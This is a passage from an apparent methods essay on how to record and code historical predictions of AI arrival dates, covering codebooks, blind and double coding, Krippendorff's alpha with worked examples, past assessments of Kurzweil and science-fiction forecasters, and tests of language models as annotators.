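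A dataset of predictions therefore needs a guide with an entry for each column, giving its question, the permitted answers and the name of whoever filled it in. The questions "Does the speaker work on AI?" and "Does the speaker rely on authority instead of an argument?" are hard to confuse when written out in full. Grace couldn't remember how she had found the error, but guessed that she was trying to repeat the comparison without the rows that AI Impacts had deleted. That suggests an easy test before publication, in which someone who did not build the file tries to reproduce the main results from it.

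### What to write down, and when

The speaker's exact words and their source are the most important things to record, because a later coder can redo everything else from them. The quotation should be long enough to include the sentences that affect its meaning, such as Simon's remarks about which jobs people would keep. The source lets a reader check doubtful quotations, such as the one Minsky denied.

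Coders should write their rules before they start. A coder who knows the study is looking for a cluster at twenty years can, even without meaning to, interpret each "within thirty years" in the way that favours the result they want. But no set of rules anticipates every phrase. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend trying the rules on a small random sample, studying the disagreements and revising the rules before coding the rest. With 95 statements, the sample might be 15, which the coders would code again under the final rules.

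It is also worthwhile to hide the speaker's name from the coder. Armstrong and Sotala suggest assessing non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them, or at least asking whether a prediction would seem more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They were discussing how to judge a prediction's quality, but a name can also influence the date a coder assigns. A coder who knows that Ray Kurzweil usually says 2029 may read that date into one of his vaguer remarks, which would make him look more consistent than his words justify.

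Blind coding has limits because a coder needs the speaker's age to interpret "in my lifetime" and will probably recognise the most famous sentences. One solution is to give the coder the speaker's year of birth but not the name, then reveal the name at a second stage and record any changes to the coding separately. For example, a coder who learns that Good wrote "odds on" can use his other papers to interpret the phrase, and readers can see what difference this made.

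A second coder should work without seeing the first one's answers. Armstrong released a copy of the data without his dates, which makes this possible. Grace and Christiano's revision is close to an outside recoding, but it records two limits instead of a single year, so it can't show how often another person following Armstrong's rules would arrive at his year.

When two readings of a statement are defensible, the coder should record both. For Minsky's "within a generation", the coder could enter 1997 as the preferred date and 1982 as the alternative, and note that the sentence seems to describe the end of the period. Averaging the two dates would give 1989, which neither reading supports.

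Ten doubtful records with two readings each produce 1,024 versions of the dataset, but an analyst needs only a few of them. Using the earliest reading of every doubtful record gives the lowest possible mean and median, and using the latest gives the highest. The analyst can report these limits alongside the results of applying each rule consistently, since the choice of rule can move a median by more than a decade.

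### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two people code four of the early forecasts. Coder A treats "within" as a deadline and coder B treats it as a span, with a generation lasting 30 years.

| Statement | Coder A | Coder B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: "within twenty years" | 1980 | 1970 | 10 |
| Good, 1962: 1978 | 1978 | 1978 | 0 |
| Minsky, 1967: "within a generation" | 1997 | 1982 | 15 |
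| Turing, 1950: "in about fifty years" | 2000 | 2000 | 0 |

They agree on half the records, but that figure treats a difference of one year like a difference of a hundred. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the differences into account and compares them with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

When the judgements are dates in years, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two coders' dates for the same statement, which here is (100 + 0 + 225 + 0) / 4 = 81.25. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 28 pairs of the eight dates in the table, regardless of coder or statement, which is about 270.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 81.25 / 270.8, or about 0.70. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

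A common rule of thumb, which goes back to Krippendorff, is to require an alpha of at least 0.8 but allow tentative conclusions from about 0.67. An alpha of 0.70 would therefore support a cautious statement that most of these speakers expected their machine before 2000, which is true of three out of four under either coder. It would not support a precise median, which is 1988 for coder A and 1980 for coder B, or a claim about the cluster at 16 to 25 years, which contains two of coder A's lead times and one of coder B's.

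With only four records, alpha is also unstable. If coder B accepted 1997 for Minsky, it would rise to 0.92. Alpha also depends on whether the analyst uses dates or lead times. Subtracting the year of each statement leaves every disagreement unchanged but spreads the values more widely, since Turing's forecast has a lead time of 50 years and Good's only 16. For the same eight judgements, alpha is then 0.84, which meets the stricter threshold.

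Distant forecasts distort alpha more. If both coders also enter 3012, the year given in a 2012 prediction of AI, alpha rises above 0.999, although they still disagree about Simon and Minsky. If they instead add McCarthy's "five to 500 years", which coder A dates to 2477 and coder B to 2229, alpha rises to 0.78 despite a new disagreement of 248 years, because the two late dates increase the expected disagreement more than the observed one. Anyone who reports alpha for predictions of AI should give it with and without the forecasts more than a century ahead, and list the largest differences between the coders.

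The formula also excludes any statement that only one coder dated. If coder A leaves Simon's "visible future" blank and coder B enters 1987, they disagree about whether the sentence contains a date, but this disagreement doesn't change alpha. Coders should separately compare which statements they left blank.

Alpha can be very low in practice. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science papers and coded 100 texts for each task without discussing hard cases. Their alphas ranged from 0.87 for whether a text contained negative campaigning to −0.02 for whether it used emotive rhetoric. Percentage agreement could be much higher than alpha. On one task, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts but alpha was only 0.37, because few texts had the feature and two people who nearly always answer "no" will mostly agree by chance.

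They then rewrote the codebook for one of the weaker tasks, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The same three people coded the same texts both times, so familiarity may explain some of the gain. The coders also had no training, which probably made their first attempts worse than a practised team's. Still, the result is good evidence that people often disagree because of the instructions, and a coder of timelines can quite easily draft better instructions for "within".

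Coders can agree closely even when the rule they follow is wrong. If both follow the deadline rule, they will both record the date 3000 for someone who says AI will "obviously" exist before 3000 AD. Nakamura and colleagues similarly point out that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while reducing accuracy.

### How much people disagreed about other forecasts

In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), Armstrong describes an experiment in reading vague forecasts. He split Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements about 2009, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order. They made 531 ratings, about three per statement. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant, and not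 to give him the benefit of the doubt.

A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia rated all but one of the same statements. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) reports the totals.

| Assessor | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil himself had counted 127 of 147 predictions correct, or 86%, though from a different list.

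The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points on nearly the same statements. The procedure may explain part of the gap, because the Youtopia group chose which statements to rate, posted their ratings on a shared sheet, and was not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. But both groups were small, and one strict person could account for much of the gap. These volunteers also needed facts about the world to judge whether forecasts had come true. Someone who only assigns dates has an easier job, but still has to interpret the same kind of wording.

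How Armstrong split the book into predictions also affected the score. He counted two consecutive sentences as separate predictions: that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads were still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered in a comment why they counted as two predictions. The same problem arises in timeline datasets when a speaker gives one date for partial AI and another for human-level AI. The codebook should include a rule for when to split a passage into two records.

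Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, describes a project he commissioned from the forecasting group Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and worked with contractors to score hundreds of predictions. Among the predictions Karnofsky considered most relevant, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

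Arb offered five dollars for every cell it changed after a reader's correction, and promised to list the criticisms it rejected as well as those it accepted. It also rated the difficulty of each prediction from one to five. Arb lowered one rating to three after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and he said he disagreed. Readers can therefore see that this rating is disputed and decide for themselves, which a spreadsheet showing only the final ratings would not have allowed.

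Some assessors avoid disagreement by dropping vague forecasts. Dan Luu reviewed futurists' predictions and found John Naisbitt's and most of Alvin Toffler's too vague to score. His summary gives an accuracy percentage for only five of the 11 people or groups it covers. The others' predictions were mostly too vague, too far in the future or too few to rate. Karnofsky mentions two older studies that found 76% and 37% of forecasts accurate, and warns that such figures mean little unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. We also need to know how many forecasts the assessors left out.

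Dropping vague statements doesn't ensure agreement about the rest. Luu checked the list behind an article that credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, and scored it at 7%. For timelines, dropping vague statements would also remove much of the early record, including Minsky's forecasts that used a lifetime or a generation as the time frame. It is better to keep such statements with a blank or an alternative date and report how many there are.

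### Language models as coders

Nakamura and colleagues gave the same texts and codebooks to 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders. On the other seven tasks, the human coders averaged 0.28 and the models between 0.29 and 0.44. Online workers paid to code some of the texts agreed with the human coders less than recent models did.

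The models also struggled with the same texts as people. On the seven better tasks, the models matched one human's label about 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. The researchers therefore suggest running several models and sending a person the texts on which the models disagree. This would be useful for a search through thousands of interviews, but the original dataset has only 95 statements, so two people can read them all.

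They propose counting all the texts that remain ambiguous as "no", then counting them all as "yes", and reporting both results. This is the same approach as using lower and upper limits for one-sided claims.

Agreement also depends on the kind of field. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), annotators recorded details of events from text. Their agreement with the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini averaged 55%, which was not significantly different from their agreement with each other. Agreement with the model was 0.89 for the country where an event took place, but annotators seldom agreed on the more loosely defined "location". In a timeline record, coders will probably agree more often on the speaker's name and the date of the statement than on the milestone.

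Only one of these tests involved extracting forecasts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked OpenAI models to find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in different runs, even with settings meant to make it consistent, and the later model o1 found between 12 and 17. In the run he reports, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb on a three-point scale, so it matched both the prediction and the score for half of Arb's entries.

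Even that result may be too favourable, because Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's and chose one run that he considered representative. He was also unsure whether the method would work where predictions are only implicit, as they are in many early statements about AI. Newer models would probably do better, but a fair test needs articles that nobody used to tune the instructions.

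Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may have learned the same habits from similar text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared two language-model classifications of forecasting questions into seven topics and reported a kappa of 0.836 (kappa is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance), but no human coder took part in that comparison. Models could also agree on a probability word and still misread the speaker, since USC Viterbi reports that chatbots use "likely" for higher odds than people do.

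A tie-breaking vote can hide the remaining doubt. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged how forecasting questions had turned out, and an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled any disagreement. That is reasonable for questions that need one answer, but a dataset of old predictions should also record the losing answer, in the field for alternative readings.

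None of these tests asked a model to turn a phrase such as "within a generation" into a year. A model may also repeat a date for Simon's famous sentence from its training text instead of following the codebook. One way to check is to change "twenty years" to "eighteen years" and the year of the statement to 1963, then see whether the model's answer changes as the codebook requires.

People still compile some current lists by hand. jessicata groups quotations from named forecasters by year, calls the list a convenience sample, and prefers specific predictions that can be checked soon. The year in a heading is not always the date the forecaster predicted. Bindu Reddy appears under 2026, but she gave only a lower limit, saying that true artificial general intelligence was "at least 18 months away".

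A reader's comment has already led jessicata to correct one dating error in the list. The reader asked why a prediction by the research group Forethought appeared under 2035, when it described a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrives. jessicata had thought it meant the decade after the prediction was made, and replaced the quotation with one about the growth of training runs.

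Another unresolved dispute concerned a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". jessicata marked this false and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure. A commenter thought lines of code were a natural reading, but suspected that Amodei had meant economically useful code and was probably wrong. A record could include both readings, each with its own verdict, next to Amodei's exact words.
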